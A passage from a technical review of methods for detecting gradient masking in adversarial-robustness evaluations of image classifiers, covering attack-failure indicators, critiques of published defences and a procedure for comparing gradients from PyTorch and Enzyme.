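Masking is easiest to detect when it is nearly complete, and a defence can partly mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 60 of 100 images, and that masking reduces PGD's successes from 60 to 40. If FGSM, random sampling and black-box attacks find only examples that PGD also finds, and PGD's success rate rises to 100% as the perturbation limit grows, none of the signs appears. Measured robust accuracy is still 20 points too high, because masking has hidden a third of the adversarial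 examples from PGD.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but concede that this won't catch everything either. It would probably miss one case in Gomes's results, feature scattering, because that defence isn't random. Feature scattering is a form of adversarial training that Ma and colleagues also tested. In Gomes's results, it kept 71.5% accuracy under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67% under SPSA, which is a black-box attack. Unbounded PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, and doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 reduced its accuracy under PGD to 61.5%. Except that SPSA beat PGD by half a point, these results pass the checks on the list, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%. The small effect of doubling the limit might have made an evaluator suspicious, but the list doesn't specify how large the effect should be.

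The signs can also conflict. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, applied a longer list of seven criteria to networks trained on MNIST with differential privacy. This training method clips gradients and adds noise to them so that the network reveals little about any single training image. Three of their networks failed five criteria. For example, PGD stopped improving after a certain number of steps or beyond a certain limit. But an unbounded Carlini and Wagner attack fooled all three networks every time, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have found no sign of masking.

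That attack needed $\ell_2$ changes of 1.34 to 1.82 to succeed on every image, compared with 1.20 for a normally trained network of the same design, which made the three networks look slightly more robust. A black-box attack limited to $\ell_2$ changes of at most 1 reversed the ranking, succeeding on 81% to 95% of images for the three networks and 19% for the normal one. An unbounded attack can therefore succeed on every image and still overestimate the size of the change needed.

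### Indicators of attack failure

The warning signs come from comparing the final results of several attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, instead examines how a single attack ran and defines six indicators, each with a remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The whole gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
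| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | EOT over the defence's randomness or over nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but ends at an image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
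| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified copy under attack but not the full defence | A better copy or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the full attack, because either fault would make the full run pointless. The next three indicators come from the completed attack. If the attack fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a small sample.

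Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, most of which earlier researchers had broken. They used 100 test images for each defence, and compared the original attack with both versions of Auto-PGD and with the same attack after applying the remedies.

| Defence | Indicators for the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
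| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
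| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither Auto-PGD loss was reliable on its own. Cross-entropy failed on defensive distillation, where the probabilities saturate, and DLR failed on the detectors. In Deep Neural Rejection, the scores could become almost equal, making the denominator of the DLR loss tiny. At least one indicator triggered in every run that left accuracy far above its final value. For k-Winners Take All, two indicators still triggered after the remedies, a correct sign that the 9% accuracy was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of the adversarially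 trained version of that defence to 0.16%.

These seven cases test whether the indicators detect failures that researchers already understood when they designed the indicators. The indicators raised no false alarms on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. But when Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on each of six more published defences, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, although they didn't go on to break any of the defences.

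This conclusion is doubtful for at least one of them, the defence by Carmon and colleagues. When Gomes tested it with unbounded PGD, its accuracy fell to 0%. The failure that Pintor and colleagues observed may therefore have come from how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit. The two sound evaluations they used as controls don't rule this out, because those used ordinary PGD.

In the tilted staircase example from the first section, only the unconstrained attack reveals the problem, because PGD keeps moving the wrong way until it reaches 0 and never changes the label. The other indicators miss it because the gradient is available, the loss barely changes within a distance of 0.001, and the search looks complete once PGD reaches the edge of the allowed region. A nonzero but incorrect gradient, like those in the diffusion purification attacks, could escape all the indicators if the unconstrained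 attack happened to succeed.

Pintor and colleagues themselves warn that an attack that triggers no indicator may still be weaker than another one.

### Masking as a matter of degree

All the checks so far give a yes or no for each symptom. Gomes wanted a number, so that researchers could compare how strongly different networks mask their gradients. He tried five measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks:

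- the length of the gradient,
- the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image,
- the average similarity between PGD's total changes after successive steps,
- the error of a straight-line prediction of the network's output, and
- the similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a nearby point on the boundary between two labels.

He judged the two measures based on PGD's path to be the best and the one based on the label boundary the worst. The table gives the similarity between FGSM and PGD for some of the networks, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

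| Network | Similarity of FGSM and PGD | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.064 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 | 0.066 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 0.121 | 11.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.447 | 73.5% | 39% |
| Feature scattering | 0.481 | 67.5% | 39% |
| Trained on PGD examples at 8/255 | 0.719 | 29.5% | 27.5% |

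The measure picks out adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. The other nine published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77, and PGD's results on them were much closer to AutoAttack's. But an undefended network scores as low as one trained on FGSM examples. A low score means the gradient's direction changes quickly near the image, which may or may not stop an attack. The score is suspicious mainly when the network also keeps high accuracy under PGD.

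A high score can also be misleading. On the tilted staircase, FGSM and PGD both move left, so their similarity is a perfect 1 even though both fail. The measure compares two attacks that use the same gradients, so it cannot detect an error that affects both in the same way.

Gomes's evidence for the measures is also partly circular. He identified the masked networks using the warning signs and the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, then checked whether the measures correlated with that gap. A measure that compares FGSM's direction with PGD's is almost certain to correlate with the difference between their results.

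*Auto-ART* (2026) uses a quick screen before running attacks that take more computation. Part of the screen measures how close an attack is to a point where following the gradient no longer improves it. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations its screen flagged did mask their gradients, so 8% were false alarms. An evaluator whose network passes the screen would instead need to know what share of masked networks it fails to flag.

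### DRIFT's finite differences

Some recent papers use a check to argue that their own results are free of masking. *DRIFT*, for example, uses the finite-difference check described in the first section. Its defence passes an image through small random filters before an ordinary classifier, and trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. An attacker who averages over the filters should then get a confused signal.

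The check measured the mismatch along ten random directions for each image, and its median was between 0.005 and 0.008, which sounds small. But the slopes themselves are smaller. The classifier was a vision transformer, whose usual input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a gradient has the reported median length of 1.67, its slope along a random direction is typically about

$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.004,$$

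with a median of about 0.003. The paper's plot of the loss around an image gives a similar slope, about 0.002. If the true slopes are of this size, a gradient of all zeros would have had a median mismatch of about 0.003 and done better on this check than the gradient that the paper tested.

The mismatch also stayed about the same as the step shrank from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$, whereas the truncation error of a central difference should fall ten-thousandfold. This is expected because the tested gradient used BPDA, which replaced the filters' derivative with a slope of 1. The mismatch doesn't prove masking either, since a BPDA gradient can fail this kind of test and still guide an attack well.

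Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the gradient is correct locally, not that following it leads to an adversarial example. A step of 0.01 along a random direction changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, roughly 600 times less than the attack's limit of 4/255. DRIFT also offers a plot of the loss as evidence against masking, but the plot covers a similarly tiny area, over which almost any smooth function looks flat.

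The paper also cites the ordinary length of its network's gradients as evidence against masking. In Gomes's data, a network trained with adversarial interpolation had an average gradient length of 0.022, close to the 0.020 of a network trained on PGD examples, yet PGD overstated the accuracy of the interpolation network by more than 30 points.

DRIFT's attack results are better evidence than its check, but still ambiguous. Under PGD with EOT, the defence kept 53.78% accuracy on one network, while a version trained without the terms that push the filters' gradients apart kept 3.70%. Those terms may have made the classifier robust or made the average gradient harder to estimate. Repeating the attack with more and more draws per step until accuracy stopped falling would help tell which.

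### Random noise in place of the gradient

A more direct way to test whether a gradient helps an attack is to replace it with something useless and see whether the attack gets worse. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, did this for a defence that compresses each image with a neural network, reconstructs it and classifies the result. One compression model, Hyperprior, looked almost perfectly robust. Under 400 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind it kept 78.92% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.20% on unaltered images. When they replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random noise, accuracy was 79.22%.

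The real gradient was therefore no better than noise. This result alone would not prove masking, because both attacks would also fail if no adversarial examples existed. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compression and used its gradient instead, and accuracy fell to 0.98%. Together, the results are strong evidence that Hyperprior's gradients were useless and that the defence was not robust.

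They reach a different verdict on models that produce more realistic reconstructions, whose robustness they say is not due to masking. Their main example, CRDR, has a setting for realism. With perturbations limited to 4/255, PGD with 400 steps left 19.22% accuracy at high realism and 7.68% at low realism. They argue that masking can't explain this, because raising the limit to 16/255 lowers accuracy to about 1% in both cases.

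That argument rules out only complete masking. As with feature scattering, an attack can succeed at a large limit and still miss many adversarial examples at a small one. The paper's main results used only 10 steps, which left the high-realism version at 36.10%, so almost half of that figure came from stopping the search too early. Räber and colleagues found that the loss around an image had a standard deviation of 0.32 for high realism, 0.33 for low realism and 0.05 for the classifier alone. They accept that both versions of CRDR may mask their gradients to some degree. The evidence is stronger for their narrower claim that more realism doesn't increase the masking than for the claim that there is no masking.

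The main text doesn't report a noise control for CRDR. Such a control probably wouldn't settle whether CRDR masks gradients, because CRDR's gradients clearly give PGD some useful information, and an attack using partly masked gradients can easily outperform random noise.

### Transfer attacks on a spiking detector

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) had to explain why a stronger attack left an object detector with a slightly higher accuracy score than a weaker one did, a result that resembled a warning sign of masking. The detector, EMS-YOLO, is built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. Ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042 but left 71% of its detections, nearly all of them wrong. The stronger attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, left an accuracy score of 0.056 but removed 89% of the detections.

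Kang and Baek give three reasons for thinking that the gradients were informative. One is that transfer attacks had almost no effect, either from other detectors to EMS-YOLO or from EMS-YOLO to other detectors. They reason that masking usually makes transfer attacks stronger than white-box ones. But a transfer attack can also fail because the two detectors differ too much, whether or not gradients are masked, so these failures are only weak evidence against masking. They acknowledge that they ran no black-box attacks that query the detector itself.

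Another reason is that an attack aimed at the neurons' internal state increased the loss of accuracy on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4% and had no measurable effect on three other spiking detectors. The increase corresponds to about 0.013 on the accuracy score, which is less than the reported variation of up to 0.03 between runs on unaltered images. Plain PGD had already removed a large part of the other detectors' accuracy, so the new attack had little left to remove.

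The remaining reason is the most convincing. More steps removed more detections, as one would expect if the gradient helps the search. The attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, which also offers a simple explanation for the odd result: Auto-PGD was better at lowering total confidence, but this didn't translate into lower accuracy. A steady improvement still doesn't show how close the attack came to the best possible one.

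Masking matters less than usual here because PGD destroyed the detector's accuracy, and that result holds however the gradients were computed. Masking could only mean that an even more damaging attack exists.

### Which causes each check can detect

The table shows what to expect from each check after an attack fails, depending on why it failed. For comparison, it includes the exact solver described in the previous section, although that solver works only on small networks.

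| Check | No adversarial example exists | Gradient correct but uninformative | Gradient incorrect | Search or loss badly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five warning signs | Usually none appear | Often appear if masking is strong, but partial masking can pass | May appear if another attack avoids the faulty gradient | May appear, especially if the unbounded attack fails |
| Attack with EOT | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls if randomness hid the direction | Little help unless the errors average out | Little help |
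| Six indicators | Usually none trigger, but the unconstrained attack may give a false alarm | Detect zero gradients and unstable losses | Detect zeros and error messages, but can miss wrong nonzero values | Detect unfinished searches and discarded successes, and some bad losses |
| Similarity of FGSM and PGD | Usually high | Low if the direction changes quickly, high if it is steadily unhelpful | High or low | Says little |
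| Finite differences with a small step | Agree | Agree | Disagree, unless the error is below the tolerance or the values have the same fault | Agree |
| Random noise as the gradient | Both attacks fail | Similar results if masking is complete, different if it is partial | Similar results if the gradient is useless | Depends on the search and the loss |
| Transfer attack | Fails | A success proves that the first attack missed something; a failure says little | The same | The same |
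| Exact solver | Proves it | Finds an example that the attack missed | The same | The same |

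## What a second set of gradients can reveal

No published study appears to have used Enzyme or another compiler tool to test a defence for gradient masking. Any account of what such a test could reveal therefore relies on inference from how the tools work and from evaluations that computed one defence's gradient in two ways inside a framework. Those evaluations suggest that a second gradient can greatly change an attack's result, but they give little reason to compute it with a compiler tool if the whole network runs in PyTorch.

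### Evidence from two gradients of one defence

SODEF is a defence that solves a differential equation while it classifies an image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared AutoAttack's results using gradients from the adjoint method with its results using ordinary backpropagation through the solver. Kassis and colleagues made a similar comparison by rerunning DiffAttack and DiffHammer, two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers, with their corrected gradient code. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

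| Defence | Attack | First gradient | Second gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | AutoAttack | 57.76% (adjoint) | 49.28% (backpropagation) |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% (earlier code) | 15.63% (corrected code) |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% (earlier code) | 10.16% (corrected code) |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% (earlier code) | 3.91% (corrected code) |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% (earlier code) | 7.81% (corrected code) |

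The classifier inside SODEF has 53.69% robust accuracy on its own. SODEF seemed to raise this by four percentage points when attacked with the adjoint gradient, but attacks with the better gradient showed that the defence lowers robust accuracy by four points. The evidence on the purifiers is slightly weaker because Kassis and colleagues reimplemented both attacks and may have changed other details.

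The same method can give different gradients depending on how it is applied. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) describes code that calls the adjoint method several times during purification instead of once. With this code, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy much further, which the paper attributes to the finer steps.

### A procedure for comparing gradients

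Suppose an evaluator has a PyTorch network and a port of it to C++ that Enzyme can differentiate. The comparison has four steps:

1. Match the outputs and precision of the two programs.
2. Compare their gradients at images that the attack visits.
3. Test any disagreement with finite differences and 64-bit arithmetic.
4. Rerun the attack with each gradient.

For their outputs to match, both programs need the same weights, input scaling and stored averages for batch normalisation. They should also use the same number format and treat subnormal numbers in the same way. If the defence is random, the evaluator should record the random numbers that PyTorch draws and load them into the port, since two languages rarely produce the same numbers from the same seed. The evaluator should then compare the logits rather than just the labels, because two programs can easily give the same label even when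 their logits differ.

For the second step, let $g$ and $h$ be the two gradients at one image. Three simple measures for comparing them are the share of pixels where exactly one of the two derivatives is zero, the share where the signs agree, and the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity alone is a poor guide for PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Suppose 100 of the 3,072 derivatives in $g$ are 1 and the rest are 0.001, and $h$ is the same except that all the small derivatives have the opposite sign. The cosine similarity is 0.9999, but only 3% of the signs agree.

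Neither number says how much the attack suffers. A more useful measure weights each sign by the size of the derivative:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i g_i \, \mathrm{sgn}(h_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

If $g$ is correct, $R$ is the share of the possible increase in loss that a very small PGD step achieves by following $h$. It is 1 if all the signs agree, 0 if $h$ is zero everywhere and −1 if every sign is reversed. In the example it is 0.94, so the wrong signs reduce the attack's first-order progress by only 6%.

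If the gradients disagree, the evaluator can look for the layer where the disagreement starts. *Muffin* (2022), a tool for testing deep-learning libraries, runs the same network in several libraries and compares the outputs, the loss and the gradients one layer at a time. It looks for a jump in the difference between libraries from one layer to the next, because a fault in one layer also affects the gradients of all the layers before it.

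Finite differences of the original network can then show which gradient is right. Checking only the pixels where the gradients disagree takes two runs of the network per pixel. If the disagreement disappears when both programs use 64-bit numbers, it probably came from rounding or underflow. If it remains, a wrong rule, a missing path or a different branch is more likely. The evaluator should also try a few neighbouring points, as Yang and colleagues did, in case the image lies on a kink, where the tools can disagree without either being wrong.

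The last step matters most, because an attack can succeed even when its gradient is wrong. Both attacks should use the same starting points, loss and number of steps, and the evaluator should test all the resulting images on the original network. Both also need enough computation, since an attack with the correct gradient could do worse than one with an approximate gradient just because it was given too little. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on purification, criticises an earlier attack on DiffPure that computed the full gradient but used too few steps or too few random draws per gradient.

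The evaluator also needs a control, because any second attack tends to find a few more adversarial examples. If each run has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 20 vulnerable images, the first run succeeds on about 10, and another run with the same gradient succeeds on about 5 of the rest. Additional successes with the second gradient are informative only if they outnumber those from extra restarts with the first.

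### How to read the result

| Comparison | Possible explanations | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Both gradients are zero | A flat step, underflow in both programs, or a network that really is locally constant | Attack the logits, or use BPDA |
| Both are nonzero and agree | Both are correct, or both have the same fault | Finite differences, then a different loss or attack |
| One is zero where the other is not | A detached tensor, flushing to zero, a shortcut for exact zeros, or storage declared constant | Finite differences at those pixels, and 64-bit arithmetic |
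| Signs differ only where derivatives are tiny | Rounding | Calculate $R$ to see whether it matters |
| Signs differ where derivatives are large | A wrong rule, type or branch, a missing path, or a deliberate substitute such as BPDA | Compare layer by layer |

When two tools compute the same gradient, it is probably correct for the program, but it may not be useful to an attack. For example, any two tools should agree on the smooth front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained, even though it misled AutoAttack.

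A disagreement doesn't prove masking either, because an attack that uses BPDA follows a substitute gradient on purpose.

### A rounding layer

PyTorch and Enzyme both return a gradient of zero on the rounding staircase from the first section. Small-step finite differences and 64-bit arithmetic also give zero, so the procedure detects no error and the rerun attack fails again.

This happened without the second tool in SABRE, a defence that cleans images before classification. Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of its code in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. The third version appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it rounded the input of its denoising network to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini removed the rounding line while building the attack and restored it for the final test, in which accuracy fell to 0%.

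The second version is a real example of the tilted staircase. Its inventors wanted a rounding function with a usable slope, and the code they wrote amounts to

$$r(x) = \lfloor x \rfloor - e x + s(x),$$

where $e$ is a small constant and $s(x)$ is a step that equals 0 or 1. The floor and the step have slope zero, so the slope of $r$ is $-e$ almost everywhere, although $r$ rises overall. Two correct tools would agree on $-e$, down to the sign, and both would send PGD away from the adversarial examples. With BPDA in place of this slope, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a network that Carlini had trained himself from the published code.

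On MNIST, where the same version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, BPDA succeeded on only 21% of images. Such coarse rounding can provide real protection, since a change of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past 0.5. Two zero gradients can therefore occur in a robust network as well as a masked one.

### A saturated softmax

If only the PyTorch program flushes subnormal numbers to zero, PyTorch returns a zero gradient for the ballot mark whose logits were 97.8 apart, and Enzyme returns a nonzero one. Changing the processor's settings could reverse this result, but an evaluator might mistake it for evidence that Enzyme had avoided a bug in PyTorch.

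Enzyme's gradient would also be incomplete. The wrong label's probability is so close to the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number that a pixel's derivative still rounds to zero if the pixel changes the gap between the logits at a rate below about 0.002.

Finite differences of the loss are also zero here, so checking the tools against them would make the wrong one look correct. If the evaluator instead compares gradients of the difference between the logits, both tools should give the same gradient, of ordinary size, and an attack that uses it no longer needs the second tool.

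### A detached tensor

A second gradient is more helpful if the evaluator has accidentally cut part of a defence out of the graph. In the earlier example, `detach()` removed the path through the cleaning routine, and PyTorch returned a slope of 1. A port that includes the routine gives the true slope of −2. Finite differences confirm this slope, and the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction when rerun.

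A second set of gradients can reveal a mistake only if the port reproduces the defence without repeating the mistake. If the programmer loads the cleaned image from a file, or marks its storage as constant in Enzyme, both sets of gradients omit the same path and so they match.

The evaluation of SABRE's first version had a related fault. SABRE's cleaning step was already differentiable, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a slope of 1. Comparing the attack's gradient with the actual program's gradient would have exposed the fault. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell below 5% under the original 7-step attack and to 0% with 100 steps. PyTorch computed the better gradient, so even this case didn't require a compiler.

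### A branch altered by optimisation

The compiler's gradient is sometimes the wrong one. For the function $h$ from the section on branches, PyTorch computes the correct slope of 1 at $x = 0$, but Enzyme may return 0 if the compiler first simplifies the code with fast-math on. If a port contains such code in its first layer, the two gradients differ at every black pixel.

Finite differences give 1, so the evaluator should keep PyTorch's gradient. An attack that starts from the unaltered image and uses Enzyme's gradient will probably succeed less often, because it can't change the black pixels. Reporting that lower success rate would overstate the network's robustness, since the drop would come from Enzyme's gradient.

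The evaluator can check whether optimisation caused the disagreement by differentiating the port before and after the compiler optimises it. Moses and Churavy built two such pipelines to compare running times, but the same pipelines could be used to test whether the gradients differ. Unlike a comparison with PyTorch, this test would keep the port, the weights and the autodiff tool the same.

### Why agreement is weaker than it looks

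Two tools provide independent evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Hückelheim and colleagues point out that the pitfalls they describe arise systematically across tools because the tools apply the same chain rule to similar operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of evaluations use a seriously wrong gradient and that two correct gradients always agree. If a second tool repeats 10% of the faults, agreement lowers the chance of a wrong gradient from 5% to about 0.5%. If it repeats 80% of them, agreement lowers the chance only to about 4%.

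Comparisons inside one library can be even less informative. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) describes an earlier testing tool that paired TensorFlow's `tf.argmax` with `tf.math.argmax`. Both names refer to the same function, so their outputs should match even if it has a bug.

Enzyme provides a more independent check than a second framework when it derives a gradient from individual additions and multiplications. It could then expose a wrong backward rule for a convolution, provided the port writes the convolution as explicit loops. But a serious error in PyTorch's convolution would probably have been noticed already, so Enzyme is more useful for checking an unusual operation in a new defence.

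### When the port is a different program

Matching the outputs on a sample of images doesn't prove that the port and the original are the same function. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most popular models on the public repository Hugging Face, and for 31 of them found inputs whose predicted label changed after the model was compiled. They had searched for inputs on which the two highest logits were almost equal, and adversarial attacks also move images towards such points.

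Chen and colleagues also deliberately built models that behave normally before compilation but respond to a hidden trigger afterwards. On clean images, the compiled models always predicted the same labels as the originals. These models are an extreme case, but they show that matching labels on clean images don't guarantee that a compiled model will behave like the original on other inputs.

The same problem affects evaluations of models on phones. According to *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), earlier studies built their attacks on substitute models, and their results depended heavily on how closely the substitute resembled the model on the phone. If such an attack fails, the cause may be the substitute. An evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing the two models' logits along the whole attack path and running the final images on the deployed model.

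### Cheaper checks

Most of what a compiler-level gradient could reveal about a PyTorch network is available for less work.

| Check | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences at chosen pixels or directions | Two runs of the network for each | Finds missing paths and wrong rules, without a second tool |
| 64-bit rerun | A change of number format, and more time and memory | Separates rounding and underflow from other faults |
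| A loss on the logits | A few lines of code | Avoids underflow in the softmax |
| Eager mode in place of compiled mode | A change of setting | Finds errors that framework compilation introduced |
| A second framework | Conversion of the network and its weights | Uses separately written derivative rules, though often the same mathematics |
| Enzyme on a port | A rewrite of the network, matching of outputs and a compiler set-up | Derives gradients from low-level code, including code that no framework can differentiate |

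SABRE's fourth version shows that simpler tests can take less work than computing a second gradient. PGD raised the defence's accuracy to 100%, but Carlini broke the defence by adding one minus sign to the attack, which reversed the direction of every step and reduced accuracy to 4%. He leaves the cause open. A second gradient could help to explain the result, since opposite signs would point to a software error and agreement would mean that the true slope was misleading. But finite differences could answer the same question without porting the code.

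Changing the attack can also make a diagnosis unnecessary. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, avoids the zero gradients of a distilled MNIST network by changing PGD's loss. It also suggests attacking the "teacher" network that the distilled one learned to imitate, then testing the resulting images on the distilled network.

Using a second framework takes more work. *Enhancing Differential Testing* notes that tools for converting models between libraries support only a limited number of operations, and a defence's unusual operations seem the most likely to be unsupported.

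Using Enzyme requires porting the classifier's code and then setting up a suitable build. According to Enzyme's documentation, its plug-in for the Clang compiler generally handles one source file at a time, so a port that spans several files needs a separate linker plug-in. For an ordinary PyTorch classifier, this work is worthwhile only if finite differences have revealed a fault that simpler checks cannot explain.

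### Code outside the framework

Enzyme is most useful when a product cleans images with a floating-point C routine. PyTorch can't differentiate the routine, but Moses and Churavy's package can insert it into the PyTorch graph. BPDA with a slope of 1 would be simpler, but it may be a poor approximation if the routine changes the image a lot. C routines often overwrite their own arrays to save memory, and Nagai and colleagues report that Enzyme handles these overwrites naturally in their physics code.

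Here the evaluator doesn't need to rewrite anything, so the gradient is that of the code the product runs. The useful comparison is between an attack that uses BPDA and one that uses Enzyme's gradient. If the Enzyme attack finds many more adversarial examples than extra restarts of the BPDA attack do, BPDA missed them because of its substitute gradient.

Deployed networks can present the same difficulty. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) proposes hiding the structure and weights of models on phones. These models use TensorFlow's TFLite format, which doesn't support computing gradients. FGSM and PGD succeeded on the ordinary models after conversion to PyTorch, but the attack tools couldn't read the obfuscated ones. The paper concludes that its method prevents gradient attacks with existing tools, but this doesn't establish whether the obfuscated models have adversarial examples. An evaluator with the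 source code of the obfuscated operations might be able to compute gradients with Enzyme.

Even then, an outside attacker may have only the compiled program, which Enzyme can't use. Inference software in C++ often selects its operations through virtual classes, and Moses and Churavy explain that a programmer who passes such an object to Enzyme has to supply a modified table of its functions. Many models on phones also store their numbers as 8-bit integers, for which Enzyme's derivative is zero. As with the rounding layer, the gradient would be correct but wouldn't help the evaluator.
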